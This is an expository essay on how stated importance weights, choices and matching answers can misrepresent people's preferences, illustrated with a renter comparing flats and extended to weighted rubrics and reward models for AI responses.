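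As a safeguard, the assistant could repeat the matching question the next day without showing the earlier answer. If the renter again says about £1,230, the preference is probably more than a passing mood, although they may just be remembering what they said. If they now say £1,150, flat B's 20-minute commute is no longer worth the extra rent at £1,200. In that case, the renter has no settled preference between the flats, and a second visit to both would be more useful than another set of weights.

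## Do stated weights mean what a scoring formula takes them to mean?

When an assistant multiplies a rent score by the renter's weight of 0.4, it gives that weight an exact meaning. Moving from the most expensive flat on the list to the cheapest adds 40 points out of 100, and moving from the worst to the best on commute or space adds 30. The renter may have meant something much vaguer, such as that rent comes first. How closely the two meanings match depends partly on how the assistant asked for the weights.

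Decision analysts commonly use one of six methods to ask people for their weights. Each method ends by scaling the answers so that the weights add up to 1.

- In *direct rating*, the renter rates each attribute separately, for example from 0 to 100. Ratings of 80 for rent, 60 for commute and 60 for space give weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.
- In *point allocation*, the renter divides 100 points among the attributes, here 40, 30 and 30.
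- In *SMART*, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the renter gives the least important attribute 10 points and scores the others against it. Commute and space get 10 each and rent gets about 13.
- In *swing weighting*, the renter gives 100 points to the worst-to-best improvement that matters most and scores the others against it, here at 75 each.
- In the *trade-off procedure*, the renter answers matching questions. Suppose rents run from £1,000 to £1,400, and a £1,400 flat with the shortest commute is as attractive as a £1,100 flat with the longest. The full improvement in commute is then worth £300 of the £400 range, so commute gets three-quarters of the weight on rent.
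- In the *analytic hierarchy process*, the renter compares attributes in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Swing weighting and the trade-off procedure show people the range of each attribute, while the other methods usually don't (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018, *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*).

### A weight needs a range

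Suppose total value runs from 0 to 1 and rent has a weight of 0.4. If the flats on the list cost between £900 and £1,000, saving £100 adds 0.4 to a flat's value. If they cost between £900 and £1,800, the same saving covers a ninth of the range and adds only 0.044. The renter cares about £100 as much as before, so the weight ought to have gone up. If every pound counts equally and the other ranges stay the same, the correct new weight is

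w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

where w is the old weight and T is the width of the new range divided by the width of the old one. With w at 0.4 and T at 9, the new weight is 0.86.

An assistant that keeps a stated weight fixed when the range of options changes can change its recommendation for no good reason. For example, a renter puts a weight of 0.55 on rent and splits the rest equally between commute and space. When rents run from £1,000 to £1,400, flat A beats flat B by 4 points. Then a flat that the renter would never take is listed at £1,800. This doubles the range of rents, so A's lead on rent shrinks from 40 points to 20, and B wins by 7 points overall.

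Stated weights and choices can also seem to conflict because they are based on different ranges. A weight of 0.4 on rents that span £400 and a weight of 0.7 on rents that span £1,400 express the same willingness to pay, if the ranges of the other criteria match. An assistant that has asked the renter for one weight and inferred the other from their choices should therefore convert both to the same range before telling the renter that they conflict.

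### Importance ratings mostly ignore the range

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments on whether people adjust their weights to the range of values on each attribute, as the formula requires. Direct importance ratings did not change with the range. Swing weights and trade-offs did, but not enough. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the size of these adjustments on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people pay more attention to ranges when a question makes them compare a gain on one attribute with a gain on another. But trade-offs also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

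Telling people to consider ranges isn't enough to make them adjust their weights correctly. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, told 20 students to take ranges into account when using SMART to weight attributes of flats and of sites for natural gas plants. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and had the students set the weights again. In 40 attempts, the students moved the weights in the right direction 19 times and got them correct once.

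In the second, much simpler experiment, the experimenter gave a car's fuel economy twice the weight of its heaviness, and then every car's fuel economy doubled. The ratio of the weights should have become 4 to 1, but 24 of 34 students said the weights should stay the same.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that people judge importance against a plausible range they already have in mind, such as what flats usually cost, and see no reason to change their answer because of one list. Six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat summarises, fit this explanation. In five of them, the weights didn't change with the range. The exception measured leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew.

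If this explanation is right, an importance rating is meaningful, but the formula multiplies it by the wrong score. Monat therefore proposes keeping the ratings and changing the scores. The renter would say which rent deserves 0 and which deserves the top score, based on their own experience and hopes, and the assistant would score every flat on that scale. A new £1,800 listing would then leave the other flats' scores unchanged. But *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights elicited over other ranges, which makes Monat's proposal less promising.

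Monat also gives an example in which partly adjusted weights still pick the wrong car. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best in every other way. With unadjusted weights, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 points to 3.0. With correct weights, which cut price to 0.18, the most expensive wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But with an adjustment of 0.62 on the index, as in Fischer's swing weights, the cheapest still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat designed the example to produce this error, and concedes that poor adjustment often leaves the result unchanged.

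### Splitting an attribute

The weights people give also depend on how finely the list of attributes divides each objective. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more total weight to the objectives described in more detail. If an assistant replaces "commute" with "journey time", "number of changes" and "reliability", the renter will probably give more total weight to commuting, even though neither the flats nor the renter has changed.

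Weber and colleagues thought that details bring an objective to mind more easily. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, instead suggest that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. If the list is rent, commute and space, an equal division gives commuting a third of the weight. Splitting commute into three items raises its share to three-fifths. Jacobi and Hobbs built a statistical model that uses this idea to correct the weights.

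A standard correction could make some people's weights worse. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) points out that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. She and two colleagues looked at individuals and found that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with students, so Marttunen and colleagues looked at the weights in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found no general tendency towards equal weights, which counts against equal division as a full explanation. But the structure of the list still seemed to matter. Many of the analysts had asked for weights in stages, first for the main objectives and then for the details under each. This can produce the opposite error, because each objective's weight is divided among its details, so a detail gets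 less weight when there are more of them.

### Starting numbers

Two methods that look almost identical can give different weights. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, found that direct rating and point allocation produced very different patterns of weights from the most important attribute to the least. They also had people repeat each task and applied both sets of answers to simulated options. The same option won both times in 88 per cent of cases with direct rating, but in only 74 per cent with point allocation. Direct rating was therefore more reliable, but not necessarily more accurate, since direct ratings were the ones that barely responded to the range in Fischer's experiments.

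Pöyhönen's explanation for such differences is that people's numbers mainly express a ranking. People start from whatever number the method suggests and move up or down in roughly even steps. The method then treats the numbers as exact ratios and scales them to add up to 1. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had the same people use five methods online. Pöyhönen illustrates the pattern with someone who weights four attributes in two ways:

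| Method | Numbers given | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, starting from 10 | 70, 40, 20, 10 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.14, 0.07 |
| Swing weighting, starting from 100 | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 0.29, 0.26, 0.24, 0.21 |

The ranking is the same, but the top attribute counts seven times as much as the bottom one under SMART and only 1.4 times as much under swing weighting.

Asking people for words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. The analytic hierarchy process lets people say that one attribute is "strongly more important" than another, which normally stands for a ratio of 5. On an alternative scale, the same phrase stood for a ratio of 2.33. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants used the phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22 per cent of comparisons on the normal scale and 18 per cent on the alternative. With only two attributes, the phrase would give the more important one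 a weight of 0.83 on the normal scale and 0.70 on the alternative.

Psychologists call this tendency to stay too close to a starting point *anchoring*. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, measured it with 146 university students in Tehran who already knew about decision methods. The students weighted cost, time, comfort and environmental impact for a journey across the city, using several methods in random order, including SMART and swing weighting. Among the 108 who put the same attributes first and last under both SMART and swing weighting, the top attribute averaged 0.42 under SMART and 0.36 under swing weighting, while the bottom one averaged 0.07 and 0.13. The other 38 students, about a quarter, changed their top attribute, their bottom one, or both.

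The trade-off procedure has no starting score, but it does have a starting level. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied this with 336 people in six European countries, who considered flats that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. For someone who ranked them in that order, the questions worked like this:

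1. In the usual version, rent is the yardstick. How far would the rent have to fall from €1,500 to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5?
2. In the reverse version, distance to the shops is the yardstick. How far would the commute have to fall from 15 kilometres to be worth as much as cutting the distance to the shops from 500 metres to 100?

In the usual version, people who stop too close to the starting level make commuting look unimportant, because a small fall in rent seems to match the whole improvement in commute. In the reverse version, they make it look important, because a small improvement in commute seems to match the whole improvement in distance to the shops. The results fit this prediction, with the middle attribute's average weight rising from 0.27 in the usual version to 0.33 in the reverse one. The average weight of the most important attribute fell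 from 0.59 to 0.55, and that of the least important fell from 0.14 to 0.12.

These average shifts are small, but some people's weights shifted a lot. One participant's weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the versions. Sun and colleagues used each person's weights from each version to rank random sets of five flats. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, where 1 means identical, so the rankings ordered roughly 15 per cent of pairs of flats differently.

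### Which faults better questions remove

Fischer's results suggest that showing people the range and asking them to trade one improvement against another corrects much, but not all, of the range problem. Splitting is harder to correct. According to Marttunen and colleagues, it has appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it. Some analysts now hide the details until people have weighted the main objectives, which should at least stop the length of the list from affecting those first weights.

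Anchoring is harder to judge. Rezaei and colleagues recommend the *best-worst method*, in which people use a scale from 1 to 9 to compare the most important attribute with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. They expect the two anchors to cancel out. Among the same 84 people, the top attribute's weight averaged 0.56 with this method, 0.43 with SMART and 0.37 with swing weighting. They take the larger weight as a sign of less bias, because SMART and swing weighting had both produced underestimates of large quantities in an earlier task with known answers. But that task tested estimation rather than preference, and a scale that runs up to 9 may itself encourage people to spread their weights out.

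Sun and colleagues similarly combine both versions of the trade-off questions, and get weights that lie mostly between those from each version alone. That would happen whichever version was closer to the truth, because the method fits the weights to both sets of answers. The compromise is sensible when nobody knows which version to trust, but the experiment can't show that it recovers people's real preferences.

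There is some evidence that teaching people how the methods work reduces the biases. Pöyhönen calls her results on this very preliminary because the groups were small. She also doubts that such methods can reliably describe people's preferences without an analyst's help, which is a serious concern for an assistant that sends out a questionnaire.

An assistant can avoid part of the problem by recording trade-offs in ordinary units. "I would pay £60 a month to save ten minutes each way" still makes sense when a new flat is added to the list, whereas a weight of 0.4 on rent may not. Anchoring can still affect the £60 figure, but the renter can recognise it as too high or too low.

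### The same faults in weighted rubrics

None of these experiments used rubrics to score AI responses, so applying their findings to rubrics is an inference. It is a strong one for splitting criteria, because it needs only arithmetic. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives every Essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and every Important one 0.7. In a rubric with one of each, the Essential criterion makes up 59 per cent of the total. If the model that writes the rubric splits the Important criterion "explains clearly" into three (defines its terms, uses short sentences and follows a logical order) and labels each one Important, the Essential criterion's share falls to 32 per cent. A person weighting a longer list would probably lower some of the other weights a little, but fixed category weights stay the same.

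Overlapping criteria have the same effect. If two items reward a warning to see a doctor, a response with the warning earns credit twice. A developer could check for this by grouping the items by topic, adding up the weights in each group and asking whether anyone would have chosen those totals.

A subtler problem is that a weight doesn't specify how bad the alternative is. If the criterion is "recommends the safe dose", a response slightly over the safe dose loses the same credit as one that recommends five times the safe dose, but whoever set the weight may have been imagining only one of these. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the general point that the ranking of options depends on the scales used to score them, even when the weights stay the same. The uneven score spreads in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*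 are an example. A rubric writer could reduce the ambiguity by describing both ends of each criterion's range before setting its weight, as in swing weighting.

### What this means for the four answers

This evidence counts most against the view that an assistant should follow stated weights, at least when the weights come from a question like "how important is rent to you?" A renter can answer that question sincerely, and the formula can still give the answer a meaning the renter didn't intend. The case for following stated weights is stronger when they come from swing or trade-off questions that show the ranges. Even then, a rule that treats every departure from the weights as the renter's error would sometimes be wrong, because the questionnaire was at fault.

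Some evidence favors following choices, but faulty stated weights don't prove that choices are sound. Weber and colleagues found somewhat less splitting bias in weights derived from holistic judgments, and von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller range bias in weights estimated by regression than in direct ratios. Neither bias disappeared, however. The psychologist Jonathan Baron also reports that people's overall ratings of options sometimes depend on the range of options in the session.

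Combining the two signals requires knowing how each method distorts weights. The experiments show the typical direction and size of these distortions for groups, but individuals vary widely. The average gaps between methods were mostly below 0.2, so the choice of method would not usually explain the whole difference between the renter's 0.4 and 0.7, though a mismatch in ranges easily could.

The case for asking the renter to resolve the conflict gains the most, because a session can uncover a misunderstood range or a double-counted attribute. Baron, too, considers asking people to resolve inconsistencies more promising than relying on overall ratings. But the session's questions also contain anchors, so the answers can depend on how a question is asked. The renter said that flat B at £1,230 would be as attractive as flat A at £1,040, so B's advantages were worth £190 a month. The assistant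 could also ask what rent would make A as attractive as B at £1,200. A consistent renter would say £1,010. If the renter says £1,060 instead, B's advantages are worth only £140. B actually costs £160 more than A, so the first answer favours B and the second favours A.

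## Do choices distort what people care about?

Asking a renter to choose a flat is another way of asking about their preferences, and it can also bias the answer. An assistant that relies on the renter's choices because their answers depend on how it asks about trade-offs may therefore introduce a different bias.

Standard theories of choice assume *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking about preferences should produce the same ranking of options. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares this to finding the heavier of two objects. Putting them on opposite sides of a balance should give the same answer as weighing each one separately. The renter said that flat B would be as attractive as flat A if B's rent were £1,230. B's rent is £1,200, so the renter should choose B. If the renter picks A a minute later without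 learning anything new, procedure invariance has failed.

### The road-safety problem

Tversky and colleagues tested the assumption with a problem about traffic accidents in Israel, which killed about 600 people a year. Programme X would reduce the deaths to 500 for $55 million a year, and Programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When one group of people chose between the programmes, 68 per cent chose X, which saved more lives but cost more.

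Another group did a matching task on the same problem, filling in one missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply a preference between the original programmes. For example, someone who says X should cost $40 million would find it overpriced at $55 million and should prefer Y. Only 4 per cent of the answers implied a preference for X.

In a second problem, people had to hire a production engineer. Candidate X scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, while candidate Y scored 78 and 91. The instructions said that both attributes mattered but that technical knowledge mattered more. In the choice task, 65 per cent picked X, who had the higher technical score, but only 34 per cent of matching answers favoured X. Across six such problems, about 62 per cent of choices and 24 per cent of matching answers favoured the option that was better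 on the more important attribute.

This gap is called the prominence effect, because psychologists call the most important attribute the *prominent* one. Anderson and Clemen tried to train the oyster managers to avoid the effect.

### One set of weights for each task

Tversky and colleagues described the effect with a *contingent weighting* model. It is an additive value model in which the weights depend on the task:

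V(x) = α F(x₁) + β G(x₂)

Here x₁ is the option's level on the prominent attribute and x₂ is its level on the other. The functions F and G turn these levels into scores and stay the same in every task. The weights α and β vary by task, and the ratio α/β is higher in choice than in matching.

In the engineer problem, X leads by 8 points on technical knowledge and trails by 15 on human relations. If the scores count at face value, X wins when α/β, the weight on technical knowledge divided by the weight on human relations, is above 15/8, or about 1.9. A person who weights technical knowledge three times as heavily as human relations when choosing, but only one and a half times as heavily when matching, will hire X and then give a matching answer that favours Y.

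The proposed reason is that people think differently in the two tasks. A chooser can pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, which takes little effort and is easy to defend ("I saved more lives"). A matcher has to produce a number, so they must consider how large each difference is and how much of one attribute is worth giving up for the other.

Some evidence suggests that how people are asked affects more than the weights they use. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people judge gambles by rating their attractiveness or naming a buying price. The two methods produced different rankings, but the differences were not those that contingent weighting predicts. Mellers and colleagues proposed that the method of asking changes how people combine the information. If that also applies to choice and matching, no adjustment to the weights would fully convert the results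 of one task into those of the other.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) found that people favoured the option that was better on the main attribute both when they chose between options and when they judged how strongly they preferred one to the other. They favoured it less when they matched options or put a monetary value on them, and ratings fell in between. In AI training, replacing a plain choice with a scale from "A much better" to "B much better" probably wouldn't remove the effect, because people using the scale are still judging strength of preference.

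In *Goal-based construction of preferences*, Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999) offered a simpler account, that people give the prominent attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Three studies supported this account and extended the effect to methods that decision analysts commonly use.

### Exaggerated choices or understated trade-offs

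The gap shows that at least one of the tasks misrepresents what people care about, but not which one. Choosers may give the main attribute too much weight because it is an easy way to justify their choice, or matchers may give it too little.

In the engineer problem, the instruction that technical knowledge is more important doesn't determine who should get the job. Someone who gives it a weight of 0.6 and human relations 0.4 follows that instruction, yet scores X at 82.0 and Y at 83.2. X wins only if the weight on technical knowledge is above about 0.65. Most choosers followed the stated ordering, which seems to favour choice, but they may have treated "more important" as if it meant "decisive".

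A rerun of the road-safety problem gives better evidence against matching. *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* (Maaravi and Heller, 2021) reports an April 2020 experiment that gave 420 people in the UK the same figures, but with pounds instead of dollars and COVID-19 instead of traffic accidents. Some people imagined working for the treasury or the health ministry, and a control group had no role. In the control group, 47 per cent of choosers picked the expensive programme, a smaller share than in 1988. But 98 per cent of matchers thought £55 million was too much for it, so the two tasks still gave very different results.

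The matchers in the control group said on average that programme X should cost about £16 million. X saves 70 more lives than Y, which costs £12 million, so they valued each extra life at about £60,000. At that rate, the 30 lives that Y saves would be worth £1.8 million, far less than Y costs. If they had valued every life at Y's cost per life, £400,000, they would have answered £40 million. Nobody asked them whether Y was worth buying, so the low figure doesn't strictly contradict anything they said. But it is hard to believe that people put so low a value on a life in the first weeks of the pandemic. They more likely anchored on the £12 million they were shown. Maaravi and Heller conclude that policymakers should match options instead of choosing between them, but a policymaker who did so could end up with a badly distorted value for a life.

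A related problem is *scale compatibility*, where an attribute counts for more when people answer in its units. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave 77 students the 1986 market value in dollars and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve companies. Half of the students predicted the companies' 1987 market values in dollars, and half predicted their ranks by market value. When one company had the higher 1986 market value and another had the better profit rank, students predicting dollars favoured the first company 72 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for students predicting ranks. In a similar experiment about students' grades, the effect shrank but didn't disappear when people picked the better of two students instead of predicting a number. Anchoring on the numbers given therefore probably explains part of the effect but not all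 of it.

People's bias towards the attribute they fill in during matching can't explain the whole gap in the road-safety result. If it could, the gap would depend on which figure was missing, because people would overweight money when filling in a cost and lives when filling in a number of deaths. But Maaravi and Heller report that the original experiments found the prominence effect whichever attribute was missing.

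In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) had the same people set a cost for a treatment and later choose between treatments. In one scenario, two cancer treatments were equally effective, but 1 per cent of patients died during the first and nobody died during the second. The first cost a million Swedish kronor per patient. People filled in a cost for the second that made the two equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the treatments at the cost they had given. If they had been indifferent, about half should have chosen each. In this and a similar scenario about back surgery, members of the Swedish public chose the safer treatment 92 per cent of the time, and specialists in setting health-care priorities did so 84 per cent of the time.

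This result also fits both readings. Someone who would accept a cost of 3 million kronor to avoid the deaths, but who started from 1 million and stopped at 1.2 million, has good reason to choose the safer treatment at 1.2 million. Persson and colleagues think biased valuations are unlikely to explain the result, partly because the specialists had experience of both tasks, but they can't rule it out. They also excluded people who gave the safer treatment no higher cost than the riskier one, which left 660 of the 1,217 members of the public in the cancer scenario. The experiment also can't show how strong the preference for safety was, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one lead to the same choice.

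### Choosing for someone whose values are known

To find out which task gives wrong answers, a researcher needs to know the right ones. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) therefore asked 80 business students to evaluate skiing holidays using a company's values instead of their own. The holidays differed in five attributes, including price, slope quality and the chance of good snow. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each improvement, and the most important attribute had 36 per cent of the total weight. After some training, each student rated 18 holidays, made 18 choices among three holidays and answered 18 matching questions by filling in a value for the most important attribute. Students earned more if their answers fitted the company's values.

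In this first study, moving from the worst to the middle level of an attribute was worth as much as moving from the middle to the best. A second study, with 60 students, used unequal steps. The researchers estimated the values implied by the students' answers and compared them with the company's.

| Error in the values implied by students' answers | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the most important attribute, first study | −7% | −9% | +46% |
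| Weight of the most important attribute, second study | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Share of an attribute's value between its worst and middle levels, first study | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| The same share, second study | +30% | +21% | −5% |

Choice did not exaggerate the most important attribute and may have slightly understated it, though the difference was not statistically significant. When choosing, the students tended to weight the top few attributes too equally. Matching greatly exaggerated the attribute whose value the students filled in, but otherwise reproduced the company's weights well.

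Choices erred differently, by giving too much weight to bad levels. In the first study, the company valued the two steps in an attribute's range equally, so half of the attribute's value should have come from the lower half of the range, but choosers behaved as if about 70 per cent did. A renter with the same bias might think that cutting a commute from 60 minutes to 40 is worth as much as cutting it from 40 to 20, but would choose as if the first cut were worth more than twice the second. People may do this because they quickly screen out options with a very bad feature, without considering whether the good features make up for it. The students were nevertheless more confident in their choices than in their ratings or matching answers.

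These results don't refute the prominence effect. Huber and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually had two attributes instead of five, and that people in them had to work out their own preferences and had no bars as a reminder. The students only had to express values they had already been given. The experiment therefore shows that choosing need not inflate the main attribute when people see the trade-offs clearly, but a renter scrolling through listings doesn't see them that way.

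People who compare AI responses for a developer are somewhere in between. They often work from guidelines that rank the criteria, which makes them agents like the students. But a ranking gives them much less information than bars showing how much each improvement is worth. They might pick the more accurate response without considering how much less clear it is, or reject a good response because of one bad paragraph. This is only an inference, since none of these experiments tested it.

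### How often people repeat a choice

Choices can also contain random errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users compared two responses to one of their own past queries, only one of which was written with access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the users judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of the pairs (68 per cent).

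| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Suppose each person has a stable preference about every pair, and each answer has the same independent chance e of being a slip. Two answers agree if both are right or both are slips, so the agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e². A rate of 68 per cent gives an e of 0.2, meaning one answer in five misreports the person's preference. This may overstate the error rate, because users could also answer "about the same", and some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals. With only ten people, the true agreement rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

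Slips of this kind distort the estimated weights less than a bias does. In the Bradley–Terry model, they mostly lower b, which measures how closely choices follow a person's values, and leave the ratios between the weights about right, so more comparisons improve the estimate. But if choosers consistently exaggerate the main attribute, more comparisons only make the analyst more certain of the wrong weights.

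Slips can't explain the prominence effect either. If everyone had preferred the cheaper road-safety programme and one person in five had slipped, 20 per cent would have chosen the expensive one, but 68 per cent did. Huber and colleagues also simulated students who answered with various amounts of random error, and couldn't reproduce the pattern they had found.

Because slight preferences were so unstable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 pairs with strong preferences to build and test its reward model. This should reduce the number of slips. But people are most likely to say "slightly better" when each response is better in a different way, so discarding those answers also removes many of the cases that would show how people trade one quality off against another.

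Bottomley and colleagues found that stated weights also vary from one occasion to the next, but their tasks were too different for a direct comparison with the 68 per cent.

### Finding out which task errs

Repeating Huber and colleagues' method with two attributes, and hiding the bars before the choices began, could settle more of the question. If people then overweighted the main attribute compared with the values they had learned, the distortion would come from choosing itself. Researchers could also randomly assign real renters to choose directly or to work out their trade-offs first, and find out a year later which group was happier with its flats. Persson and colleagues suggest measuring how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before people switched to the other one. If people gave a matching answer of 1.2 million kronor and switched at 1.3 million, the two tasks would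 have produced nearly the same value, but a switch at 5 million would mean that at least one result was badly wrong.

Until then, neither signal can be the standard for correcting the other. The renter's choices imply a weight of 0.7 on rent, compared with a stated 0.4, a gap the prominence effect would produce if rent is the prominent attribute. An assistant that simply follows choices may therefore send the renter to flats that are cheap but otherwise poor. But matching questions also have a large bias, so an assistant that uses them to obtain stated weights and treats those weights as correct has the same problem.

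Estimating one preference from both signals is harder because the size of the biases is unknown. People overweighted the filled-in attribute twice as much in one of Huber and colleagues' studies as in the other, and choosers overweighted the main attribute in 1988 but slightly underweighted it in 2002. A developer could reasonably allow for a bias in a particular direction, but would need data from the product's own users to know how far to correct.

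Reconciliation has the same problem, because it also relies on matching questions. The renter's session ended with a weight of 0.46 on rent and flat A ahead by 2 points. If the question inflated the weight on rent by 23 per cent, as in the second skiing study, the true weight is about 0.37 and flat B leads by 4 points. The assistant can check by asking the renter to fill in a commute instead, which should inflate the weight on commuting and so favour B. If B wins when the renter fills in a rent, or A wins when the renter fills in a commute, this bias can't explain the result.

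## Do people know what drives their choices?

The renter states a weight of 0.4 for rent but chooses as if the weight were 0.7. A badly worded question or a distorted choice could produce that gap. The renter may also lack self-insight, sincerely believing that commute and space strongly influence their choices when they have little effect.

However, a renter who states a weight may be describing how they have been choosing or how they would like to choose. Only a description of past choices can be wrong in the sense that psychologists have tested. A renter who says 0.4 because they want to stop taking cheap, cramped flats may know that they have been choosing based on rent.

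### How policy capturing works

To test self-insight, researchers need an estimate of a person's weights that doesn't depend on what the person says, and policy capturing provides one. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) illustrates the method with a study of 81 British judges who decided whether to release defendants on bail.

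1. The researchers listed attributes that might matter, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. They found nine by reading legal guidelines and earlier research, interviewing judges and watching hearings.
2. They wrote 41 imaginary cases in which these attributes varied.
3. Each judge decided every case, choosing between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody.
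4. The usual next step is to run a separate regression for each person, with the decisions as the output and the attributes as the inputs. The results are the person's captured weights.
5. The researchers kept seven cases aside to test whether each judge's captured policy predicted new decisions. Another seven were repeats, which showed how consistently the judge decided.
6. After deciding the cases, the judges ranked the attributes by importance, and the researchers could compare these rankings with the captured policies.

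The same steps work on an AI model that scores outputs and reports its own weights.

Using regression to study self-insight has two weaknesses. First, if cheap flats are nearly always far from work, it is hard to tell from a regression whether the renter was attracted by the rent or indifferent to the commute. Second, a good fit is weak evidence that someone weighs the attributes at all. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) explains that a weighted sum will fit noisy data well whenever more of an attribute consistently raises or consistently lowers the judgment, even if the weights are far from ideal.

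### Early doubts about self-insight

In an early study from 1954, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests and could not accurately say how they had weighted the evidence. In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research and concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgments. People tended to overstate the importance of minor attributes and understate the importance of the few that drove most of their judgments.

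In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with plausible theories about what ought to matter. On this account, a renter says that space is important because people generally think it is, and the answer is right only if that general belief happens to be true of the renter.

People's apparent lack of insight may come partly from the methods used to measure it. Dhami and Mumpower report that captured policies, the models fitted to people's judgments, contain about three attributes on average, counting only those with a statistically significant effect. With a few dozen cases, an attribute with a small but real effect can easily miss that threshold, so a person who mentions it seems to overstate its importance. Anchoring on the numbers in a question can also make people overstate the importance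 of minor attributes, particularly in swing weighting.

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty avoided the second problem in studies published in 1989 and 1992. They showed people several sets of weights, including the set captured from their own judgments, and asked them to pick out their own rather than state numbers. Dhami and Mumpower report that people were quite successful. This suggests that people know more about their weights than they can express in figures. But someone can recognise a policy from a single distinctive feature. The renter could pick out the right set because rent comes first, and still not know whether its weight is 0.4 or 0.7.

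### Learning what diamonds cost

Captured weights are only estimates, so a mismatch with stated weights doesn't show which set is wrong. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, solved this by teaching people weights that the researchers had chosen. Nine students at a university in Los Angeles saw 100 imaginary diamonds on a screen, each rated from 0 to 10 on cut, colour, clarity and carat (a measure of size). They guessed the price of each stone and then saw the true one, which a computer calculated as

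price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500

plus a small random error. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.27 for cut, 0.07 for colour, 0.13 for clarity and 0.53 for carat. The students never saw this formula. Afterwards they ranked the attributes and gave them weights using SMART, the method that starts the least important attribute at 10.

John and Edwards used each student's stated weights to score the 100 stones and compared the results with scores based on the true weights. The typical correlation was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weights inferred from the students' price guesses did slightly better, at 0.97. Using only carat would have given 0.86, and weighting everything equally would have given 0.76.

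These correlations make the stated weights look more accurate than they may have been. If the ratings on the four attributes are unrelated, a student who gave cut and carat 0.4 each and got the other two right would still reach a correlation of about 0.95, despite missing that carat counts twice as much as cut. Three of the nine students also gave weights that didn't match their own guesses. All three put cut first, although their guesses showed they had learned the formula well. They may have been repeating a belief about real diamonds, which is the kind of error Nisbett and Wilson described.

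In a second experiment, four people learned the prices of stones whose colour and clarity ratings rose together. Their stated weights also did very well, but this is an easy test, because when attributes rise together, even poor weights give totals similar to those from good ones. Another four saw stones on which a high colour rating usually came with a low clarity rating, and a high cut rating with a low carat rating. Two of them never learned the prices well, and the results were inconclusive. Unfortunately, this condition is the most like choosing a flat, where a low rent often comes with a long commute or little space.

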